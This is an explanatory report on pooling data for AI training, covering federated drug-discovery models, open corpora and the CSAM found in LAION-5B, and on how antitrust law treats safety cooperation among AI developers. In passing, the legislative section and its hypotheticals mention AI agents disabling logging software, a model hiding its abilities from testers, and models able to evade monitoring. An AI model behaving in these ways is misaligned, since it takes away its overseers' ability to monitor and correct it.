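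The joint model therefore placed the molecule correctly in about 189 more cases than the original. Chance could shift these percentages by about three points either way, so the improvement is real for this test set. But it does not measure the benefit of pooling, because any one company could have improved the public model with its own data. The fair comparison is with models fine-tuned on a single company's structures, and Apheris says the joint model beat all of those too. Apheris also says the joint model led the best public model by 10 or 11 points. Inc. Russia reports that this public model, Boltz-2, scored about 40% on accurate predictions.

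The test structures came from the same five companies as the training data, so the result shows improvement on the kind of chemistry those companies work on, and other companies might gain less. The model still put the molecule in the wrong place more than half the time. Inc. Russia reports that the work had not passed peer review when the results appeared in September 2026, and that independent researchers could not freely test the model. More structures of the same kind will probably not fix some errors. Proteins in a cell move about in water, as Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* points out, and a still image of a crystal does not show that movement.

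Outsiders cannot use the improved model either. Amsen expected the project to improve the public tool for everyone, but Apheris states that the weights belong to the participating companies. In 2025 Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, which reprints part of a Nature report, had already reported that there were no plans to share the consortium's model beyond its members. Drug companies do fund open releases of the original model, OpenFold, partly to avoid depending on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. They seem willing to pay for a tool their rivals can also use, as long as they can keep the version trained on their confidential data to themselves.

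Better algorithms may compete with pooled data. Scientific American reports that Isomorphic, DeepMind's drug discovery sister company, says its closed system beats Boltz-2 at predicting how tightly molecules bind. AlQuraishi was especially impressed by its results on molecules quite unlike those in its training data. If one company can do that with a new design, a consortium that pools data to improve an older design could soon lose its advantage.

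Better predictions, whatever their source, affect only a small part of drug development. Aled Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, told Amsen that they might cut the first year to six months, in a process that usually takes 10 to 20 years. No drug designed by AI had reached the market by April 2026.

### Trials with language and medical images

Other recent tests support the method but give less evidence about how it works between rivals. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters on chemistry questions across four American supercomputers. The researchers divided the questions by type, so that one machine had mostly reactions and another mostly the properties of molecules. Over eight rounds, the joint model reduced its error on a common test from 1.39 to 0.37, and it beat the models that each machine trained alone.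 But a model trained mostly on reactions will struggle with the rest of the test, so a comparison with one model trained on all the questions in one place would have been a harder test. The four sites also belong to the US Department of Energy and had no secrets to protect from each other.

Researchers have made that more demanding comparison for brain scans. *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability* (2026) describes a model that locates tumours. On a scale from 0 (no overlap with the true tumour) to 1 (a perfect match), the model scored 0.60 when four participants trained it jointly and 0.59 when the researchers pooled all the data. The difference is well within the margin of error. Models trained by one participant alone stopped improving early because they ran out of data. This was a predictive task, but Apheris found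 the same for generative models of proteins when it simulated a federation on Nvidia's cloud. Keeping data apart need not make a model worse, which suggests that MELLODDY's gains were small because the extra data added little, not because the companies kept it on separate servers.

### Why chatbot developers keep their text

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share jailbreaks, but they do not appear to pool the text on which they train their models. Their data is part of what distinguishes their products. They take steps to stop rivals from training even on their models' outputs, so they are unlikely to share their training data.

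Federated learning would not remove this obstacle, because every participant receives the current model in every round. The drug companies gave nothing away by sharing OpenFold3, since anyone could already download it. If Anthropic and OpenAI improved Claude in the same way, Anthropic would be giving its main competitor its most valuable asset. They could start from a public model instead, but the result might well be worse than what each already sells. Each update to a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would also take up two terabytes, a thousand times as much as one of the drug companies' updates.

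Other people also have claims on the data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books, after authors accused it of downloading pirated copies. A developer that gave such files to a rival would create more copies it could be sued over, and a detailed inventory for the pool's other members would give the authors strong evidence. Publishers who license their archives to one developer would want to be paid again by the next. Users who let a company train on their conversations did not agree to let its competitors do so, and European data protection law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. If each developer keeps its own data and trains on it locally, that solves only some of these problems, because a company with no right to train on a book for itself has no right to train on it for a consortium either. European competition law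 also has rules for data pools.

Even a lawful pool might not improve a model much. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as the amount of training text, D, grows. For large models with limited data, the loss is roughly proportional to D to the power of −0.095, so doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%. Suppose two developers each have 15 trillion words, but 12 trillion are the same because both collected them from the public web. Together they have 18 trillion different words, only 20% more than each had alone, and the loss falls by less than 2%. This calculation ignores quality, and some private text is far more useful than a web page. For instance, a record of how expert programmers corrected an AI agent's mistakes might improve a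 rival's model a great deal, so its owner would not want to share it.

### A corpus that anyone may use

Developers can avoid most of the legal problems by pooling only text that its owners have already released. The Common Pile, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners published in June 2025, contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, books and encyclopedias. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues describe the dataset and test it by training two language models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion.

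The Comma models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on a similar amount of text without the same licence restrictions. This is good evidence that a small model does not need unlicensed text to reach that standard. However, Llama 1 and 2 came out in 2023 and were well behind the best models by the time the Common Pile appeared. Nobody has trained a frontier model on openly licensed text alone, so it is unknown how much that restriction would reduce performance at that scale.

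The Common Pile's benefit is mainly ethical. Its models were no better than comparable ones, but they were trained on fewer people's work without permission. Open licences are an imperfect form of permission. Someone can upload a recording under an open licence without owning the song in the background, and a writer who chose such a licence in 2010 probably did not expect their work to help train a chatbot.

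### The flaw in LAION-5B

Everyone who uses an open dataset inherits its faults. LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. It contains links to 5.85 billion images on the web and their captions. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on part of it.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of LAION's links led to images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is illegal, so he could not download the most suspicious ones to check them. He narrowed the search using LAION's own estimates of how likely an image was to be unsafe, then checked the candidates with hash matching and a classifier. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm his findings. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million. The true number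 was probably higher, since hash matching finds only known images and many links had already stopped working.

LAION withdrew the dataset within days. Repairing it took more than eight months, and LAION couldn't look at the images either. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre supplied hashes of known links and images, which LAION compared with its own records. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed, 1,008 of which came from Thiel's work. People who had copied the original could compare it with the new version and delete the links that had been removed.

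This cleaned the dataset but did not change models that had already learned from the pictures, and people had been copying and adapting Stable Diffusion for more than a year. Thiel recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. A company that built its product on one of these models might not have known that it had inherited the problem.

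Thiel could find the images because LAION had published its list. No outsider could check the five drug companies' structures in the same way, and even the companies could not see each other's. Apheris says that they checked data locally against a shared specification and settled discrepancies in joint discussions. That should catch a wrongly formatted file, but it is less likely to catch a systematic error in one company's laboratory. Federated learning makes such errors harder to find because it keeps each company's data private, and they would pass into a model that all five use, which is the danger of monoculture.

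### When pooling is worth the trouble

These results suggest that pooling works best when data is scarce. Private structures made a large difference to OpenFold3 because the public archive had so few like them. In MELLODDY, the companies that already had plenty of data gained least.

The data should also be complementary. A second copy of a web page adds little to a model's training, but four laboratories that each specialise in a different part of chemistry can fill one another's gaps. Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data. Companies mostly study molecules related to known diseases and often don't record experiments that found nothing, and pooling similar collections doesn't fill the gaps they share.

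Pooled data has to be comparable. If one laboratory records a result at body temperature and another at room temperature, the model may learn the difference between the laboratories instead of the difference between the molecules. Laboratories produce data on antibodies and similar drugs under especially varied conditions, and five companies in a project called FAITE are testing whether federated learning can handle it.

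Companies can create missing data together, and they then have less reason to keep it secret. Engkvist suggested that this might be better than more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca belongs to Ligand-AI, which is led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium and publishes new data on how proteins interact with billions of molecules. OpenBind, based at the Diamond Light Source in Britain, hopes that it and other facilities will eventually determine half a million structures. It released its first dataset and a predictive model in May 2026 (University of Oxford, *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery*, 2026). Outsiders can check this data and small companies can use it, which is not true of a private federation. But it is expensive to produce, and the decades of results in company archives remain private.

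A new project will test whether pooling can help when the partners' data are less comparable. In September 2026, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson began jointly training a model to predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* reports that they will combine three kinds of measurement without converting them to a common standard, and will include a very large number of molecules that did not bind in experiments. The companies expect the final models in early 2027. The task is closer to MELLODDY's than to OpenFold3's, so a gain of ten points or more would suggest that the newer methods and the negative results were responsible. If the companies also published each partner's gain beside the amount of data it contributed, we could see whether the largest contributors still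 gain the least.

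## What competition law allows rivals to do together

The drug companies that trained OpenFold3 together sell competing medicines, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum sell competing models. Agreements between competitors can break the law even if they make products safer, and company lawyers have advised AI developers to limit what they share. But competitors can lawfully collaborate in many ways. The legal risk depends much more on what an agreement restricts than on why the companies made it.

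### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade, because a company that promises its output to one customer can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court has therefore long held that Section 1 prohibits only unreasonable restraints.

Section 1 also requires an agreement. It did not apply when Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining its next model. If Google read the announcement and decided to wait as well, that would not be an agreement either. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstances, such as private meetings followed by identical delays that would have made no business sense for one company alone.

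An agreement is per se illegal if courts condemn agreements of its kind without examining their actual effects. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually per se illegal because judges have learned that they almost always harm buyers. Companies that fix prices cannot defend themselves by showing that their price was fair.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The Supreme Court described three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies must then show that the agreement helped competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

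The Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring civil cases. Private plaintiffs bring most civil cases and normally collect three times their losses if they win, so rivals that work together risk lawsuits even under a friendly government.

Since the choice of test often decides the case, companies try to show that a restriction is part of a larger cooperative project. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, which goes back to an 1898 opinion by Judge William Howard Taft, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint activity and reasonably necessary to it. For example, someone who buys a bakery may want the seller to promise not to open another across the street, because customers might follow the seller. Lawyers call a restriction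 that isn't part of such a project a "naked" restraint.

Suppose two AI developers write a set of hacking tests together and promise not to train their models on the questions. The promise is ancillary because training on them would make the tests useless. A further promise not to sell security products to each other's customers would not be ancillary, since the tests would work just as well without it.

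*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) shows the limits of this argument. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, restricted how many football games its members could televise. The U.S. Department of Justice argued against per se condemnation, because the colleges had a legitimate cooperative relationship and courts had little experience with such arrangements. The Supreme Court agreed, since colleges cannot play football against each other without common rules. But the NCAA lost under the rule of reason, because it could not show that limiting broadcasts made the sport better. AI developers would have a harder time defending a joint slowdown, because they can build models without their rivals' cooperation.

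### Why a safety motive did not save the engineers

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethical rule that kept engineers from bidding against each other on price. An engineer could discuss fees only after the client had made an initial choice of engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The argument was serious, because a badly designed bridge can kill people.

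The trial court had struck down the rule without deciding whether price competition would make engineering more dangerous, and the Supreme Court agreed that the trial court did not have to decide this. The justices held that courts applying the rule of reason consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. A defendant cannot argue that competition itself is harmful, so an industry that believes this has to persuade Congress. The Court called the society's attempt to make that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

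The Court left some room for ethical rules, saying that ethical norms can sometimes promote competition. The society's rule was very broad, covering simple as well as complicated projects and expert as well as inexperienced clients, but the justices said the society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids.

Amodei's argument that competition leads developers to neglect safety has much the same form as the engineers'. Developers could reply that the engineers restricted prices, which affect safety only indirectly, while a delay for testing addresses the danger directly. That reply would help under the rule of reason, because it makes the delay look necessary, but not if a court considered the delay a naked restriction on output. Holland & Knight warns that even a compelling safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement of that kind.

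Antitrust law does not exempt other good causes either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their very low fees. Higher fees might have given poor people a better defence, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was per se illegal.

### Information, standards and access

Most consortium work doesn't restrict output, so courts would judge it under the rule of reason. For exchanges of information, the Supreme Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court applied this to oil companies that shared what they paid their staff. Sharing is more suspicious if the information is current or about the future, specific to individual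 companies, and unavailable to the public.

By these criteria, a report that a certain phrasing gets past a model's safeguards is fairly safe to share, even though it is current and confidential, because it reveals nothing about prices or plans. A report that an unreleased model has become very good at finding software flaws is riskier, since a rival could infer what its competitor will soon sell. Sharing the planned release date is riskier still, and the recipient rarely needs it to fix its own model. AI developers also face more risk because there are only a few of them, which makes coordination easier than in an industry with fifty companies.

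Companies often reduce the risk by giving their figures to an outsider who publishes only the total, but the total can still reveal information about rivals when few companies take part. If three developers report training budgets of $4 billion, $5 billion and $6 billion to an accountant who announces the $15 billion total, the first can subtract its own budget and learn that the other two are spending $11 billion between them. American officials once told health care providers that a survey was normally safe if an outsider ran it, the data was more than three months old, and at least five providers took part, with none supplying more than a quarter of any statistic. They withdrew that advice in 2023 because they thought it too permissive.

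Joint standards can help buyers by making products compatible or easier to compare, but a company can also use them to keep a competitor's product off the market. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) involved an American fire protection association's electrical safety code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. The code allowed steel tubing for electrical wires, and a manufacturer of plastic tubing proposed adding it. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million in damages, before tripling.

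The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence future laws, which companies may lawfully do together. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, but said that private standard-setting can benefit competition if experts decide on the merits and the procedures keep interested members from biasing the result. A consortium that writes a test for AI models would therefore face less legal risk if people with no stake in any model could vote and if it recorded its technical reasons.

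Courts also consider whom a joint project leaves out. The Associated Press, a news agency that American newspapers owned together, used to admit most newspapers easily but made it expensive and difficult for a member's local rival to join. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that this was illegal, although the rival could buy news from other agencies. The Court was more lenient in 1985, in a case about an office supplies cooperative that had expelled a retailer. It refused to treat an exclusion as illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that rivals needed to compete.

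The Frontier Model Forum's collections of jailbreaks probably don't meet that condition, because developers outside the Forum can find jailbreaks themselves or read published ones. A consortium's safety certificate might meet it if large customers refused to buy a model without one.

### Two cases about cleaner cars

American carmakers began working together on pollution controls in the 1950s, and according to TIME the federal government encouraged them. In 1955 they signed an agreement to license their patents on control devices to each other. They also agreed to exchange technical data, and to publish results or offer a device to the public only if all of them consented, so one company could hold back a device that the others were ready to sell.

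In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. One device, which cost buyers $5 to $10, fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. All cars had it from the 1963 models onwards, but the Department claimed the companies could have installed it a year earlier if they had not agreed to wait. It also claimed they had said exhaust controls were technologically impossible for all 1966 models, then installed them after outside companies developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint work the government said it wanted.

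The carmakers and the government settled before a court decided who was right. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) records that a grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anybody and that the parties negotiated the settlement for eight months. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the settlement, barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution-control devices or to limit each company's freedom to choose its own installation dates, but expressly allowed lawful joint research on those devices.

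The people who breathed the smog got nothing from the case. States and cities sued the carmakers, seeking remedies that included control devices on cars already on the road. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the same court dismissed dozens of these suits. The judge noted that the patent agreement was not illegal in itself, and held that antitrust law exists to protect competition, not to clean the air. An appeal also failed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). If AI developers agreed to leave out a safeguard that protected outsiders, the government could sue to end the agreement, but a company in Hugging Face's position might recover little or nothing under antitrust law.

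The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, later proved a similar case against BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies held technical meetings about a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. According to *The car emission cleaning cartel*, by the law firm Ashurst, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tank and how far a car should go between refills, and reached a common understanding about average AdBlue consumption.

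Those numbers limit how clean a car can be, because a 20-litre tank that has to last 20,000 kilometres can supply only one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A company that wanted to remove more of the pollution by using 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres would have needed a 30-litre tank or a refill after about 13,300 kilometres. By agreeing on the tank size and the distance, the companies also removed much of the pressure to clean the exhaust better than their rivals did.

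All five companies met the legal standard for emissions in principle. The Commission objected that they had removed uncertainty about each other's plans to go beyond the legal requirements, EUbusiness reports. It treated this as an infringement "by object", meaning an agreement so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, with no agreement on prices, customers or output.

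The fines came to €875 million. The Volkswagen group had to pay about €500 million and BMW about €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), while Daimler received full immunity under a programme that rewards cooperation with investigations. The Commission had reduced the fines by 20%, from about €1.1 billion, because the case was new. AI developers that made a similar agreement now could hardly claim the same discount.

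But the Commission accepted much of what the carmakers did together. Reed Smith (2021), another law firm, lists a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck, discussions of the fluid's quality and joint work on dosing software. These made the system easier to use and did not stop any company from building a cleaner car. The equivalent for AI developers might be a common format for safety reports, while an agreement not to test more thoroughly than the law requires would resemble the agreement on tanks.

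### What American law already protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, gives joint research projects two protections. Courts have to judge them under the rule of reason, and if the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of their written agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses plus interest and costs, instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks the Act would probably protect developers that designed safety tests together or exchanged technical benchmarks.

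The Act would probably not protect a joint pause. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute a product, agreements to divide a market, and exchanges of information on prices, costs or sales that the project does not reasonably require. Felstead also points out that the Act refers to companies making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation between two safety teams might not qualify.

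Congress extended the Act to standards organisations in 2004, but only to those that are open, balance different interests, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of its members' representatives, would struggle to meet these conditions. OASIS Open, which hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, was set up to write open standards and looks like a better fit. Even if an organisation qualifies, the extension protects only the organisation and not the companies that take part in it.

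For reports about attacks, companies can also rely on a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, this does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, the abilities of their models or release dates. The statement also describes only how the agencies will use their discretion. Judges may find it persuasive, but customers can still sue.

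The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting private companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or ways to defend against one, for cybersecurity purposes. A developer that warned others about the stolen credentials in the Hugging Face attack would have a strong claim to this protection. Sharing a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus fits the exemption less well, because the victim is not a computer system.

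Distillation is also hard to classify under the Act, which does not count conduct as a threat if it only breaks consumer terms of service. Using thousands of fraudulent accounts probably goes beyond that, but a single paying customer who trains a model on the answers may not. This uncertainty could partly explain the caution Bloomberg found among the companies using the Forum to detect distillation.

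The exemption is also temporary. MeriTalk reports that the Act was due to expire in September 2025, and that Congress has extended it through 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. A Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed in July, and debate had still not begun by early November. If Congress does nothing, companies will keep their protection for what they have already shared but will have only the 2014 statement to rely on for new reports.

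Companies with an unusual plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The Department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter describes the Department's present intention, which could change. In 2025 Felstead suggested that AI developers had not asked because they feared an unclear reply that would leave them worse off. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Department's antitrust work, said in September 2026 that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.

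Until December 2024, companies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the two agencies published in 2000. The guidelines contained "safety zones" for projects the agencies would normally not challenge. A collaboration qualified if its members' combined market share was no more than 20%, and joint research qualified if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. The largest AI developers would have had difficulty meeting either condition. But the guidelines also set out when the agencies would consider a restriction reasonably necessary to a joint project, and companies now have to work that out from court decisions. The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in 2026.

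### The European test and data pools

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its list of examples includes limits on "production, markets, technical development, or investment". Unlike American per se rules, however, Article 101 lets companies defend any agreement if they can prove all of four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
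2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to it.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

A joint slowdown would have trouble meeting the last two conditions. The developers would have to show that each could not simply test its own model for longer. Wider participation would also make the slowdown more effective but harder to justify legally. If only two of six leading developers slow down, the other four take their customers and the danger remains. If all six slow down, customers have no other leading developer to switch to, so the fourth condition becomes very hard to satisfy.

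Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a data pool can be lawful, and can even benefit competition, if it lets companies build products that none could build alone. The main concerns are what members learn about each other and who can join. The Commission recommends that members use an independent trustee or a separate team to handle sensitive data, and that each member see only its own data and the combined result. Federated learning comes close to this arrangement, though a finished model can still reveal something about its training data.

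European judges ruled in 2006 that a register of borrowers' debts shared by banks in Spain was lawful in principle if the market was not highly concentrated, banks could not identify which lender had supplied a record, and every lender could join on the same terms. In 2022 the Commission accepted promises from Insurance Ireland, a trade association, to make it easier for insurers to join its shared database of claims, because insurers kept out would have found it harder to compete.

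By these standards, the drug companies behind the improved OpenFold3 look fairly safe. They keep the model to themselves, but other companies can start from the public version, use their own structures or form another group. Their legal position would be weaker if no company could design drugs competitively without the joint model. If the three largest developers pooled chatbot conversations, they would attract more suspicion from the start, because the market is concentrated and the conversations reveal what customers want.

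### Five agreements among three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C together sell 70% of access to frontier models, so they are too large for most safety zones. They consider five agreements, listed from least to most risky.

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the United States | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of attacks | Exempt for cyber threats; otherwise rule of reason | Reports that reveal plans or unreleased abilities |
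| Use a common test | Rule of reason | A test that favours one member's product |
| Apply a common release threshold | Uncertain | Deciding together when a rival may sell |
| Delay their next models together | Probably per se illegal | Limiting output |
| Cap the computing power used in training | Very probably per se illegal | Limiting output, investment and progress |

The attack reports carry little legal risk because they help each company repair its own product and leave it free to decide everything else. A, B and C should remove launch dates and customer names from the reports and have lawyers check any that describe new abilities. Sharing the reports with smaller developers would reduce the legal risk further and protect more users.

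A common test is nearly as safe, provided that each developer decides for itself what to do about its score. Publishing the scores can even increase competition, because customers can then compare the models. The risk is in how the developers write the test. If developer A's staff know that developer B's model handles long documents badly and fill the test with long documents for no technical reason, B could make an argument like the one that succeeded in *Allied Tube*.

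The release threshold would restrict what customers can buy. The developers could argue that their promise to hold back models that cross it is ancillary to their joint testing, but the tests would produce the same scores without the promise. A court might apply the rule of reason if an independent body chose the threshold on technical grounds and the restriction covered only dangerous models. In Europe, each developer would also have to remain free to set stricter limits for itself. If they agreed to do no more than the threshold required, they would repeat the carmakers' mistake.

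A joint delay is riskier because it keeps products from customers whether or not a particular model has failed a test. Felstead uses four designs from a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett to show how the antitrust risk depends on the form of the pause. If each developer pauses voluntarily, without any understanding between them, there is little antitrust concern. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court would probably see it as an ordinary limit on output. In the third design, each developer contracts separately with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This gives them some argument for the rule of reason, but one developer's result would still stop another's work. In the fourth, a law requires the pause, and developers that obeyed it would not violate antitrust law.

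A promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead thinks the decision to stop competing might be unilateral, but that assisting the other company would presumably require its consent, and so an agreement.

The cap on computing power is the riskiest because it limits every model, including those that nobody considers dangerous. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ calculations per model, A has already trained one with that amount, and C was planning to use three times as much to overtake A. C loses that chance, and its customers lose the better model. Chip makers and cloud companies also lose sales. To check compliance, the developers would have to tell each other about their training plans, which competition authorities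 want rivals to keep secret. A cap also closely matches two of the examples in Article 101, limits on technical development and on investment.

Some lawyers might reverse the order of the last two, because a delay withholds a finished product while a cap only limits an input. However, a delay has an end date, and developers can tie it to a particular danger and a set of tests, which would help them if a court were willing to consider justifications. The three developers can also jointly ask a government to impose either measure, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Otherwise they would need a new exemption from Congress, which leading antitrust officials have so far been reluctant to support.

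## Should safety agreements be exempt from antitrust law?

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bipartisan bill that would exempt some safety agreements from antitrust law. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914) would let rivals share information and also delay their models together. Allowing joint delays is a much larger change to the law than the narrow carveout for sharing information described in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

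### What the bill would permit

The exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would apply only to certain serious risks, and the bill lists six.

| Risk the bill covers | An example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese developer copies a model through fake accounts |
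| AI gives substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons | A jailbreak makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes people to lose control of it | An agent shuts down part of a power grid |
| People become much less able to monitor, restrict or switch off an AI | Agents disable the software that records their actions |
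| AI improves itself and creates a substantial risk of one of these harms | A model trains a successor that hides its abilities from testers |
| Someone gains unauthorised access that creates such a risk, or does so for one of the four countries | A thief copies a model's weights |

The list does not include fraud, defamation or AI-made images of child abuse, so the bill would do little for companies that exchange signals through Lantern.

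Under the bill, companies could exchange both information about a covered risk and "assistance", which includes software, data and staff. For example, Anthropic could lend OpenAI an engineer to help repair a weakness. Both would have to act in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with the risk, meaning that only an insubstantial part of what they do could serve another purpose. A company that receives information would need reasonable internal controls on its use. These rules are stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, for which the Forum describes no penalty. A company that used a rival's report to plan its next product would lose the bill's exemption.

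The provision on delays would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could then act without the department's approval or a waiting period, and the bill doesn't limit how long a restriction can last. Because the provision covers limits as well as delays, it could also protect a cap on computing power, which is probably the hardest agreement to defend under present law. Amodei's worry about AI that helps to build its successors fits the fifth risk on the list.

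If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that they met the conditions. Suppose three developers delay their next models for six months because tests show that the models can evade monitoring. Each postpones $2 billion of spending while it keeps selling its current model. The saving alone would not disqualify them, because the exemption in the bill depends on their purpose. But if emails showed that executives had agreed to the delay largely to save money, the companies would lose the exemption, and customers could seek triple damages.

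*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, states that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. But the bill applies that list only to its provision on sharing information, not to the one on delays. Companies that used a delay to raise prices would still struggle to show that safety was their exclusive purpose, but an explicit ban would be clearer. The public would also find it hard to watch for abuse, because the bill exempts the notices from freedom of information requests and forbids the department to release them. A customer might never learn of a delay unless the companies announced it.

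The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), President Trump argues that slowing down would let China get ahead. An Attorney General who agreed could argue in court that the exemption should not protect an agreement to slow down, because an American delay would increase the danger from Chinese AI.

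### The Latta amendment and the defence bill

Latta had proposed a similar exemption in June as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill. Supporters of small measures often try to attach them to this bill because Congress passes it every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers almost the same risks but gives the competition authorities more power.

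| | Latta amendment, June | Separate bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for joint delays | Exchanging information or help to coordinate a delay | Coordinating a delay or signing an agreement to delay |
| Who receives the notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who can seek an injunction | Attorney General or FTC | Attorney General |
| When the exemption gives way | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive acts | The companies fail to prove their purpose; an injunction is also possible if the covered risks would rise overall |

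The change in the last row favours the companies most. Under the amendment, the FTC could decide that a joint delay was unreasonably harming buyers and remove the protection, even if the developers sincerely wanted to prevent an accident. Under the July bill, sincere developers would keep their protection from damages however much the delay harmed competition. A court could stop the delay only if the delay was likely to make AI more dangerous.

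The exemption's progress since then is harder to follow. On 15 September, Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had folded the Banks-Schiff measure into the defence bill, but according to Asianet Newsable, this came from one person familiar with the matter. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. Both accounts could be true if the exemption was in a draft that lawmakers then negotiated. Gold's past tense and the word "sought" in the headline suggest that the exemption's place in the bill was no longer secure.

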